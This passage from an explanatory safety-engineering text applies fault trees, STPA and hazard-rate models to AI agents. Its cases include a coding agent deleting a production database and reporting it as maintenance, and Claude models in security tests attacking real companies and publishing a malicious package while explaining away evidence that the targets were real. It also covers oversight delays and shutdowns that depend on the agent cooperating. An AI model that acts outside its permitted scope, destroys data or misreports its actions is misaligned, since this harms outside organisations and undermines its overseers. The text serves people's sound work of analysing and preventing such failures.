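PocketOS had more than one copy of its data. With several copies, "no usable backup" becomes an AND gate, because every copy has to be unusable, and each copy has its own OR gate underneath:

$$U=(V_1+O_1)(V_2+O_2)\cdots$$

On the Saturday, Crane knew of backups on the deleted volume and a three-month-old copy. Being on that volume or being that old was enough to make a copy useless, so according to this tree the top event had happened. Railway also had an intact disaster backup that Crane didn't know about.

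A customer can't count on such a rescue. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, another customer, shkumbin, asked Railway to recover a project deleted months earlier, and its support bot answered that the company doesn't restore data that users have deleted. The data may really have been gone after so long, but the bot's answer described a general policy. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* also warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups and that only exported copies kept off-site survive the deletion of a volume or project. It recommends practising a restore and recording how long it took and how old the copy was. An analyst could use those two figures to judge how seriously to take $O$.

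The tree also has only one way to delete the volume. A fuller version would have an OR gate there, with branches for the agent, an employee, an intruder and the provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the data of a fund worth \$124 billion, despite replication to other regions. The fund recovered its data only because it had a backup with a different company. A cut set for that accident contains no agent or token, so a better model or a narrower token wouldn't help.

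This affects what should count as a separate copy. Railway depends on Google Cloud, which blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026 and took it offline, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion. A copy elsewhere in the same Railway account would also have been a poor safeguard against the agent, since an account-wide token gives access to everything in the account.

The wording of the top event matters too. PocketOS avoided permanent loss, but its customers spent a Saturday without their recent bookings. If the top event is "customers can't find their bookings for a whole working day", then it happened. In that tree, a backup counts only if somebody can restore it within hours. The off-site copy came too late, but a hold that let Crane undo the deletion at once would have prevented the disruption.

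### Order and standby parts

An ordinary AND gate doesn't represent the order in which events happen, but order sometimes decides the outcome. Vesely and colleagues describe an American Civil War battle in which General Beauregard sent an officer a message and then two amended versions, each by a different messenger. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong order, and this hurt Beauregard's side even though no messenger had failed.

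A priority-AND gate produces its output only if the inputs occur in a specified order. If a company's nightly backup program stops working and an agent later deletes the database, the company loses everything added since the last good backup. If the deletion comes first, the company can restore last night's copy. Suppose each event independently has a 10% chance of happening at a random time in a year, and nobody repairs the backup program. An ordinary AND gate gives a 1% chance that both happen. Only half of those cases have the harmful order, so the priority-AND gate gives 0.5%.

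Vesely and colleagues remark that analysts don't usually need a specific sequence of events. For agents they probably need one more often. An approval protects a payment only if it comes first, and a test protects a release only if the agent runs it before the release. A tree with an ordinary AND gate looks the same whether the agent checks before or after it acts.

A spare gate represents standby parts that take over when the main part fails. Its output occurs when the main part and every spare have failed or are otherwise unavailable. The analyst also specifies how likely a spare is to fail while idle. A hot spare fails as often as a part in use, and a cold spare can't fail until it starts work. If each part fails at a constant rate of once per 1,000 hours, the chance that a pair has failed within 100 hours is

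$$\text{hot: }(1-e^{-0.1})^2\approx0.9\%\qquad\text{cold: }1-e^{-0.1}(1+0.1)\approx0.5\%$$

The harness for a long run might have a second model on standby in case the main provider goes down. The standby model won't wear out while idle, but its access key may expire or somebody may change the tools it relies on, so treating it as a cold spare would be too optimistic unless somebody tests it regularly.

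Several main parts can share one spare. Suppose five overnight agents all call the same on-call engineer when they get stuck. Five separate trees would each show the engineer as available. With a shared spare gate, the first agent to call takes the engineer, and the other four have nobody until its problem is solved.

A tree with gates like these is a dynamic fault tree. Minimal cut sets can't fully describe it because they leave out the order of failures. Analysts instead list every state the system could be in, with the probability of moving from one to another, or simulate the system many times. The list grows quickly. Ten parts that can each be working or failed give 1,024 states, and tracking the order in which they failed adds more.

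### Do fault trees need broken parts?

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees for their study of coding agents at an AI laboratory but chose other methods. One of their reasons was that fault trees trace accidents to failures of individual parts, so they miss hazards that arise from interactions between parts.

A fault tree can include events in which no part fails. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave an untimely command. The bridge hasn't failed, but they still call the event a fault, a word they use for any unwanted event, including a working part obeying a bad command. The PocketOS tree contains no broken parts. The token gave the access it was built to give, and Railway's API carried out a valid request.

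The objection is stronger as a description of what analysts are likely to find. The PocketOS tree is easy to draw after the accident. Beforehand, anyone could have chosen the loss of production data as a top event, and asking what could delete the volume would have led to the tokens. The missing hold would have been harder to find, because the dashboard had one. A fault tree offers no systematic way to search for commands that are dangerous in some circumstances, whereas STPA is designed for that search.

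### Can a model's choice have a probability?

One objection to this calculation is that it needs a value for $p$, but a model's behaviour has no stable rate. Carlucci and colleagues argue that numerical estimates for loss of control have little basis, because researchers haven't agreed on how to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature.

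Boeing had a similar problem with pilots. It put crews in flight simulators to estimate how often they made mistakes, and described the work as slow and sometimes painful. It also noted that a failure rate can change during a flight, since an engine fails more often at full power than when idling.

An agent's rate of wrong deletions probably varies in the same way, with most of the risk in runs where something blocks the task. The analyst can therefore divide $A$ into an obstacle and the agent's response to it. If a credential error occurs in one run in 50, and the agent responds with a wrong deletion one time in 20, the product is the one in 1,000 used above. Testers would need many thousands of ordinary runs to measure that figure directly, but they could measure how often the agent responds with a wrong deletion in a few hundred runs by causing a credential error in each one. The result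 would apply only to that version of the agent and that kind of obstacle.

When nobody can run such a test, the analyst can still check whether the decision depends on $p$. If $p$ is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the chance of loss over 2,000 runs is between 18% and almost 100% without a hold, and between 1% and 63% with one. No one should report either range as an estimate of the company's risk, but the hold greatly lowers the chance of loss at both ends. If $p$ is high, the hold may not be enough by itself, which is a reason to keep a separate backup.

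### Do AND gates assume independence?

The gate itself doesn't. It states that several things must all be true, whatever the connection between them. Independence enters when somebody multiplies the probabilities, and Vesely and colleagues tell analysts to define each later input as "given the occurrence of" the earlier ones where there is a dependency. For a wrong deletion $A$ and a missed cancellation $M$, the correct formula is

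$$P(A\text{ and }M)=P(A)\times P(M\mid A)$$

The 5% for the hold must therefore be the share of agents' wrong deletions that nobody cancels in time. A figure based on people's deletions could be far too low, because a person who deletes the wrong volume often realises it straight away, while an agent may report the deletion as routine maintenance. If people missed half of the agent's wrong deletions, the chance of loss over 2,000 runs would be 63% instead of 9.5%.

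Crane wrote that two safeguards, Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules, failed at the same time. Both were text that the same model was supposed to read and obey. An analyst who drew them as two inputs to an AND gate and multiplied two small probabilities would repeat the mistake with the shared fuel tank. It would be more accurate to include both in the agent's choice, $A$, and look for protection elsewhere. How safeguards fail together matters even more once monitors are involved.

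### Accidents without a trigger

Carlucci and colleagues also object that a fault tree assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The PocketOS tree suggests a partial answer. Its conditions arose at different times. Before the agent hit the credential error, somebody had built the older route without a hold, Railway had put the backups on the volume, and Crane had created the token for another purpose. An analyst who reviewed the tree every month could record each condition as it became true and see the number of remaining barriers fall, even though no single change looked like an accident.

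A fault tree works less well when the loss is gradual. Suppose reviewers approve an agent's code a little faster each week because the last batch was fine. There is no single moment at which oversight is lost. The analyst could use a threshold as the top event, such as approval of more than 90% of changes within a minute, but the threshold would be arbitrary. The tree would also leave out how quick approvals encourage quicker ones, because a fault tree has no loops and can't represent feedback. Carlucci and colleagues are right to prefer other methods for that problem.

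### The tree without numbers

Vesely and colleagues stress that a fault tree is a qualitative model, though analysts may also use it for calculations. According to Boeing, a fault tree helps engineers find the weak points in a design whether or not they quantify the tree.

The easiest thing to look for in a fault tree is a cut set with few events. The analyst crosses out every condition that is already true and counts the events that remain. If only one remains, the system has a single point of failure, whatever the value of $p$. Crossing out $K$, $N$ and $V$ would have shown PocketOS that its data depended entirely on one choice by one model.

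The analyst can also see how much of the tree each fix covers. A hold or a narrower token interrupts both cut sets, because $N$ and $K$ appear in each. Moving the backup to another site addresses only $V$, so the company would still lose data if that backup were too old. If the provider deletes the data, a backup with another company helps, but the customer's token makes no difference.

Most of the changes that Crane demanded correspond to events in the tree. Limits on tokens would reduce $K$, and separate storage for backups would reduce $V$. A confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself would add a new event to both cut sets, because somebody would have to approve the wrong deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour hold to its API and delayed the deletion of the backups. These changes don't make the agent's choice less uncertain, but they give somebody two days to correct it.

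The event "no hold" should have its own branch, with an OR gate joining every route by which an agent could delete the volume, because one unprotected route is enough. An analyst who looked only at Railway's dashboard would have found a 48-hour delay and ruled the event out. In a post written before the accident, Abdelwahab described the function behind delayed deletion. It deleted a volume immediately if the request didn't specify a delay, or if required details such as the user's identity were missing. This default was dangerous whether or not the agent's command passed through the function, because an incomplete request removed the protection. It would be safer to hold every deletion unless somebody explicitly approves an immediate one.

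## How can an accident happen when no part has failed?

Parts that all meet their specifications can still cause an accident if they affect one another in a way nobody planned for. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensitive sensors in its legs were meant to detect the landing, but unfolding the legs also set them off. This was expected, but nobody wrote it into the software's requirements, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running yet. The programmers had set it to start early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered a landing when the legs unfolded and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

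### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. A broken part can cause an accident, but so can a missing rule or an instruction that arrives too late.

If every airline chose its own routes and times, each flight might be well planned, but too many aircraft could still arrive in Chicago at 5 pm. An engineer couldn't find this danger by inspecting any one aircraft, because it comes from how the flights interact. Air traffic controllers prevent it by keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart.

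Older methods usually divide a system into parts, study each part and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if parts behave the same way alone as they do together and if feedback between them doesn't matter. For example, a car rental company in Washington state fitted cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, which then blocked the ferries in port until tow trucks came. The device worked as designed, so testing it in a car park would not have revealed the problem.

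### Controllers and what they believe

In STAMP, a controller is anything, such as a pilot, a program or an AI agent, that gives commands to influence a process. It uses feedback about the process to update its process model, which is its estimate of the process's state. Its control algorithm is how it chooses commands based on that estimate.

Thomas (2024) draws the lander's crash as a loop of this kind. The vibrating legs produced false feedback, so the computer's process model wrongly showed the spacecraft on the ground, and the computer disabled the thrusters. Its rule for choosing commands was sound, since thrusters should stop after a landing.

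An agent appears twice in such a diagram. It controls files and accounts through its tools, while people and the harness control the agent. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, write that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas built a method called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on this model. In the first step, analysts list losses and hazards and turn each hazard into a safety constraint. They can add a second constraint for when the first is violated. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and if they come closer, somebody must detect it and prevent a collision. Their handbook recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in them, because the hazards are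 supposed to define what unsafe means.

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands point down and feedback points up. It shows who can command whom, though commands may not be obeyed. For each controller, analysts ask what information it needs to do its job and what feedback would keep that information accurate. An automatic brake that engages on landing needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, which could come from switches that detect weight on the wheels. Sometimes analysts can find a flaw from the diagram alone, such as a controller that gives commands but gets no feedback.

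The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. Analysts take each command and consider four ways it could lead to a hazard:

| Way a command can be unsafe | Example from an aircraft's automatic brakes |
|---|---|
| Not given | The brakes don't engage after landing |
| Given | The brakes engage during a normal takeoff |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The brakes engage too long after touchdown |
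| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Each entry must state the circumstances, because braking is dangerous only in some of them. It must give the actual circumstances, not the controller's estimate of them. "The brakes engage during takeoff" is correct, but "the brakes engage because the computer registers a landing" mixes the command with one of its possible causes. Analysts list a dangerous command even if a safeguard against it already exists, since the safeguard might not work.

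Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, meaning that any unsafe command will fit one of them. But an analyst can still overlook a command or the circumstances that make it dangerous.

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe one might not work. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure for this step, partly because newcomers may get stuck. Carlucci and colleagues summarise it as four questions. Applied to an operator who should stop an agent, they might produce these answers:

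- The operator has accurate feedback but decides badly, for example by waiting for a manager's approval.
- The feedback is late, missing or false, so the operator doesn't know there is a problem.
- The operator gives the right command, but it goes to the wrong agent.
- The command reaches the right agent, but programs that the agent started earlier keep running.

### Tests that reached real systems

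Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. In each test, a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew this.

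The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then realised the target was real and stopped. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

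For an STPA of these tests, the loss could be harm to outside organisations. The hazard would be that a model with orders to attack can reach systems outside the exercise. Staff at the two companies control the test environment and can stop a run, while the model controls the machines it can reach. Some unsafe control actions would be:

| Way | Unsafe control action | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
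| Not given | Staff don't block internet access before a run | Yes |
| Given | The model attacks a machine that belongs to an outside organisation | Yes |
| Too late | Staff suspend the tests after models have reached real systems | Yes, about six months after the earliest incident |
| Stopped too soon | Staff lift the network block while a run is still going | No, this is hypothetical |

The staff had a false process model too, because they believed the network was sealed. Anthropic attributes this belief to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Better feedback could have corrected it, but nobody had carefully checked every route to the internet or was watching the logs in real time. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the activity either.

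Anthropic then put its own false belief into the prompt, so each model started with the same mistake. The prompt also set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden information.

### Evidence that the model discounted

Unlike the lander's computer, which received a false signal, Mythos 5 received many accurate signals and explained them away. For example, when automated security scanners installed its package, it interpreted the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

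To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise this evidence, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the earlier history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified new evidence as real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. A controller can therefore receive feedback that its belief is wrong and still not correct it.

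In July, Anthropic came close to concluding that the false belief caused the attack when it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. In September, it wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

In further experiments, Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the system was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, whatever evidence it was given. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing there, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

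Mythos 5 often acted even when it thought the target might be real, so the problem was in its control algorithm as well as its process model. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but wrongly thought it had permission to attack it, and clues that the attack was unauthorised made it much less likely to continue. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. These experiments can't fully reproduce the original runs, and language models graded many of the results, but they are better evidence than the models' own explanations.

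Instructions also lost their effect quickly. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A single instruction at the start is therefore weak protection on a run of ten hours or more.

### Constraints for the next test

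Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company's new rules address several of the causes above, though the paper doesn't say the company used STPA to find those causes. Test operators must verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, which gives them the feedback they lacked. They must also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline. During the run, a monitor should alert a person and end the exercise if the model leaves its permitted scope.

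Operators should also write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, but the second becomes false, and a model that believes it may conclude that every system it can reach is simulated.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents were a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. All four tests came from one supplier, and a sealed network would have prevented all the break-ins. But the models' decisions also mattered. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An STPA would set constraints for both the staff and the model, so analysts wouldn't have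 to blame only one.

### Responsibilities without an owner

Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods, including STPA and systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), to their generic laboratory, where a coding agent can change the company's own software. STECA is used to find gaps in a concept of operations, a document that describes who will control a planned system, what they may do and what feedback they will get. AI companies don't publish one, so the researchers wrote one from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws.

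They found about 50 points to record about completeness and consistency. The public documents were fairly detailed about technical controls, such as access restrictions and monitoring, but much less so about who was responsible for them. Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model can access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the summaries that California law requires
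- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in the system falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The documents also name an executive who can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can order a deployment reduced. They describe software that blocks forbidden commands but don't identify who decides what to forbid. Reviewers check individual code changes, so they may not notice a policy becoming looser over many small revisions.

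These findings apply only to public documents, as Carlucci and colleagues stress. A company may have assigned every responsibility internally, but an outsider who doesn't know who owns a control can't check whether the owner is doing the job.

### A correct command that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues included three controllers in their STPA: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One unsafe control action is that the oversight team shuts down the agent after it has produced harmful output. This could happen even when the shutdown command works, because the approval procedure is slow or the warning sits in a queue.

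To avoid this, people must be able to detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before it does harm:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{stop}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

The laboratory's 30-minute delay before human review is the researchers' main example of a delay that may break this rule. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a review 30 minutes later would have been far too late to stop it. The actual delay can be longer because, according to public descriptions, reviews start after a session ends. If the agent makes a harmful change in the first minute of an eight-hour session, reviewers may not see it until the next shift.

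If oversight is too slow, Carlucci and colleagues would require the system to slow the agent down or hold back its output. Slowing the agent down helps when harm builds up over many actions, but does little against a single destructive command, which the system has to hold back.

The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, and another copy of the model grouped them into 35 types. Some point to specific tests. For example, an engineer could remove an agent's permission while the agent still has a working credential issued before the change. If a shutdown command needs the agent's cooperation, an unresponsive agent could also delay the shutdown indefinitely.

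### Small changes that add up

Analysts use the third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), to find ways that normal variation in everyday work can combine into a dangerous result. They divide the work into functions, record what each one needs and produces, and trace how variation in one affects the others. In the laboratory, these functions included writing code with the agent, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting policy.

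Carlucci and colleagues identified four patterns. In the first, pressure to work faster weakens several controls at once. Staff grant more exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review process while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they weaken safeguards that should back one another up.

In the second pattern, a company replaces its model overnight but leaves its monitors calibrated to the old one. In the third, the agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, the mistake may end up in the tests as correct behavior. In the fourth, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, then checks whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful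 reviewer with plenty of time could make this error.

The third pattern is hard to show in a fault tree, which can't represent a loop. But FRAM is meant for work that analysts have observed, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents, so the patterns are plausible predictions that a company would need to check against its own records. The method also assumes that variation comes from people and systems trying to do their jobs, so it isn't designed for an agent that deliberately avoids its monitors.

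### Testing a policy that nobody can read

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. It produces a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions from observations. An analyst can't divide this policy into separate controllers for steering and braking, because one neural network does everything.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into phases. It defines losses and hazards as usual, then tests the trained policy in each phase under changed conditions, such as wind or sensor noise. Analysts describe what goes wrong using the four kinds of unsafe control action, and use the results to set operating limits or change the training.

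They tried this on a simulated delivery drone in a forest. For obstacle avoidance, the drone had to pass a tree and reach a point on the other side:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The analysis also found that, in calm air, the drone always got past the tree but sometimes came closer to it than the required 0.25 metres. An engineer who counted only successful flights would have missed this hazard.

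The 55% comes from only 20 flights, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%, at 95% confidence. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to its training, including wind of up to 4.5 m/s. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their results, because the drone broke the separation rule even without wind. They added wind to the training and increased the penalty for flying too close, but don't report whether these changes helped.

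The approach could also apply to agents built on language models. An analyst might divide an overnight purchasing job into reading orders, buying stock and reporting, then test each phase with late replies or conflicting instructions. Like the drone tests, these tests would find only the failures that the chosen conditions trigger.

### STPA or the older methods?

Carlucci and colleagues set FMEA aside because it lists the failures of individual components, which is much the same reason they set fault trees aside. But a fault tree doesn't have to include a broken part, as the PocketOS tree showed. An analyst could draw one for Anthropic's tests by putting three events under an AND gate: the network is open, the model attacks an outside system, and nobody stops it in time. An FMEA with a row for network isolation would also have revealed the open connection.

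Both methods might have missed the misleading sentence in the prompt, "You have no internet access," because it looks like a harmless description and the people who wrote it thought it was true. Analysts using STPA are more likely to notice the problem because they ask what each controller believes and where that belief comes from. This is a better argument for STPA than the claim that the older methods can handle only broken parts.

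Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They add that in some cases the analysts didn't know the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Blind testing is a good design, but the handbook gives no details and refers readers to presentations at MIT workshops on STAMP and STPA. Leveson and Thomas also promote STPA, so they have an interest in the result.

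Rismani and colleagues provide some support from AI with their study of an image generator, in which STPA found communication failures that FMEA missed. But the same group did both analyses on one product, so ideas from one analysis could have influenced the other. A stronger test would have separate teams analyze the same agent, each using one method, and compare their findings with the failures that later occurred.

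Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts using STPA would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which at least record the analysts' judgements so that others can challenge them. Fault trees and FMEA also depend on judgement, so this variation is hardly a reason to prefer those older methods, but it is a reason to have a second team repeat an important analysis.

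The lack of probabilities is a bigger disadvantage. Each STPA finding traces back to a loss, so analysts can rank findings by how serious that loss is, but STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their scenarios because they have no data on how often any of them happens. A company that had 35 types of scenario and could afford to address only five would need another way to choose.

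There is also little evidence that STPA prevents accidents in AI. Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that the hazards they describe occur at any company. Barrett and colleagues cover a simple control system and leave for later work more complex arrangements, such as several agents working together or systems that change their own training. The case for STPA in AI rests mainly on its record in other industries and on how plausible its findings seem.

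Analysts can combine STPA with fault trees. For example, they could use STPA to find that starting a run with an open network is dangerous, then put that event in a fault tree to see which other safeguards could still prevent a loss. They could also estimate the event's probability by checking the network before each run and counting how often it is open.

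## How likely is a failure over a long run?

An agent that gets almost every step right can still be likely to fail if the run is long enough. Suppose a task has $N$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and an error at one step doesn't change the odds at the others. The chance that it gets every step right is

$$P(\text{all steps right})=p\times p\times\cdots\times p=p^N$$

Wang and colleagues use this as a baseline. At $p=0.99$, the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. For other values, setting $p^N$ equal to one half gives

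$$N_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

An agent that errs once in 1,000 steps has an even chance of having made at least one error after about 693 steps. To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, it could err only about once in 100,000 steps.

The formula overstates the chance of failure if the agent can recover, and most of the successful runs in the terminal study contained an error that the agent later corrected. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, but the true chance of failure could be higher or lower as a result. For example, if most of the errors occur in a few runs, more runs finish without an error than the formula predicts.

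### Failure rates that change during a run

A more general formula replaces the fixed $p$ with a hazard rate, $\lambda_t$, which is the chance that a run fails at step $t$ if it hasn't failed already. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with hazards in the sense of dangerous states.) To survive $N$ steps, a run has to survive each one in turn:

$$S_N=(1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t)$$

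A constant rate gives $p^N$ again, with $p=1-\lambda$. A falling rate would suit an agent that usually fails by misunderstanding the task at the start, and a rising rate would suit one whose notes slowly fill with mistakes.

Three hypothetical agents show why the difference matters. The first has a 5% chance of failing at each step until step 10 and a 0.1% chance at each step afterwards. The second has a 0.6% chance at every step. The third has a 0.1% chance at each step until step 90 and a 5% chance at each step afterwards.

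| Hazard rate | Survive 10 steps | Survive 100 steps | Survive 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Constant | 94% | 55% | 30% |
| Rising | 99% | 55% | 0.3% |

A team that tested all three agents for exactly 100 steps would find them equally reliable. If the team then doubled the length of the run, one agent would fail only slightly more often, while another would fail almost every time.

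An analyst can estimate the failure rate at each step from test records by dividing the number of runs that failed at that step by the number that reached it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of analysis for episodes of up to 20 steps. It also uses a regression that gives each step its own base rate and adjusts for the model and the test conditions. The study measures when an agent first makes a "claim", which ends the episode, so its rates don't describe failure in general. But the same method would work for any failure if the analyst can identify the step at which it occurred.

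### The half-life argument

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how their success falls as tasks get longer. It measures a task's length by estimating how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts success half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

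The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's early results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord reasons that a task requires getting past a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more of them. If each minute of human work carries the same risk, then an agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability

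$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

This makes $h$ a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks. By the same formula, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it.

The measured gaps are wider. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For GPT-5, tdo's LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) quotes METR's figures, and METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 show a wider gap still:

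| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | – | – | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |

A wide gap means that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a half-life predicts. Other researchers tried a curve with one more parameter:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^a}$$

Here $s$ sets the scale. The hazard rate is constant if $a=1$, falls if $a<1$ and rises if $a>1$. One analysis estimated $a$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and near 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis and concluded that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on.

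If so, an agent that had worked safely for six hours would be less likely to fail in the seventh.

### How reliable are the newest horizons?

The estimates for the strongest models are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) reports that correcting a mistake METR found in its method lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally.

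The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's January 2026 announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and some of those times are guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers who checked runs on tasks of more than eight hours judged at least 16% of the scored successes illegitimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes the abilities of public models as getting harder to measure.

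The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

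The owner of an unattended agent would usually want a success rate far above 50%, and there the choice of curve matters enormously. Applied to the February figure for Opus 4.6, the half-life formula gives a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes. METR fits a different curve,

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. If this curve passes through the 50% and 80% figures for Opus 4.6, its 99% horizon is about nine seconds. Neither answer deserves much trust. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

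### Does the risk really fall during a task?

The failure rate could fall over time simply because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant 1% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and 50% in each hour of a hard one. Across all the tasks, 25.5% of runs fail in the first hour. Of the runs still going at the start of each later hour, 17% fail in the second and 11% in the third. The overall rate falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, which leaves a larger share of easy ones.

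METR's tasks do seem to differ in this way. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a time-horizon curve alone can't rule out the illusion. (This is not the Zhao of the terminal study.) If $\beta$ is below 1, falling, constant and rising rates within each task can produce exactly the same curve, given the right mixture of easy and hard tasks, so measuring the curve better wouldn't help. If $\beta$ is above 1, then of the simple shapes that Zhao considers, only a rising rate fits.

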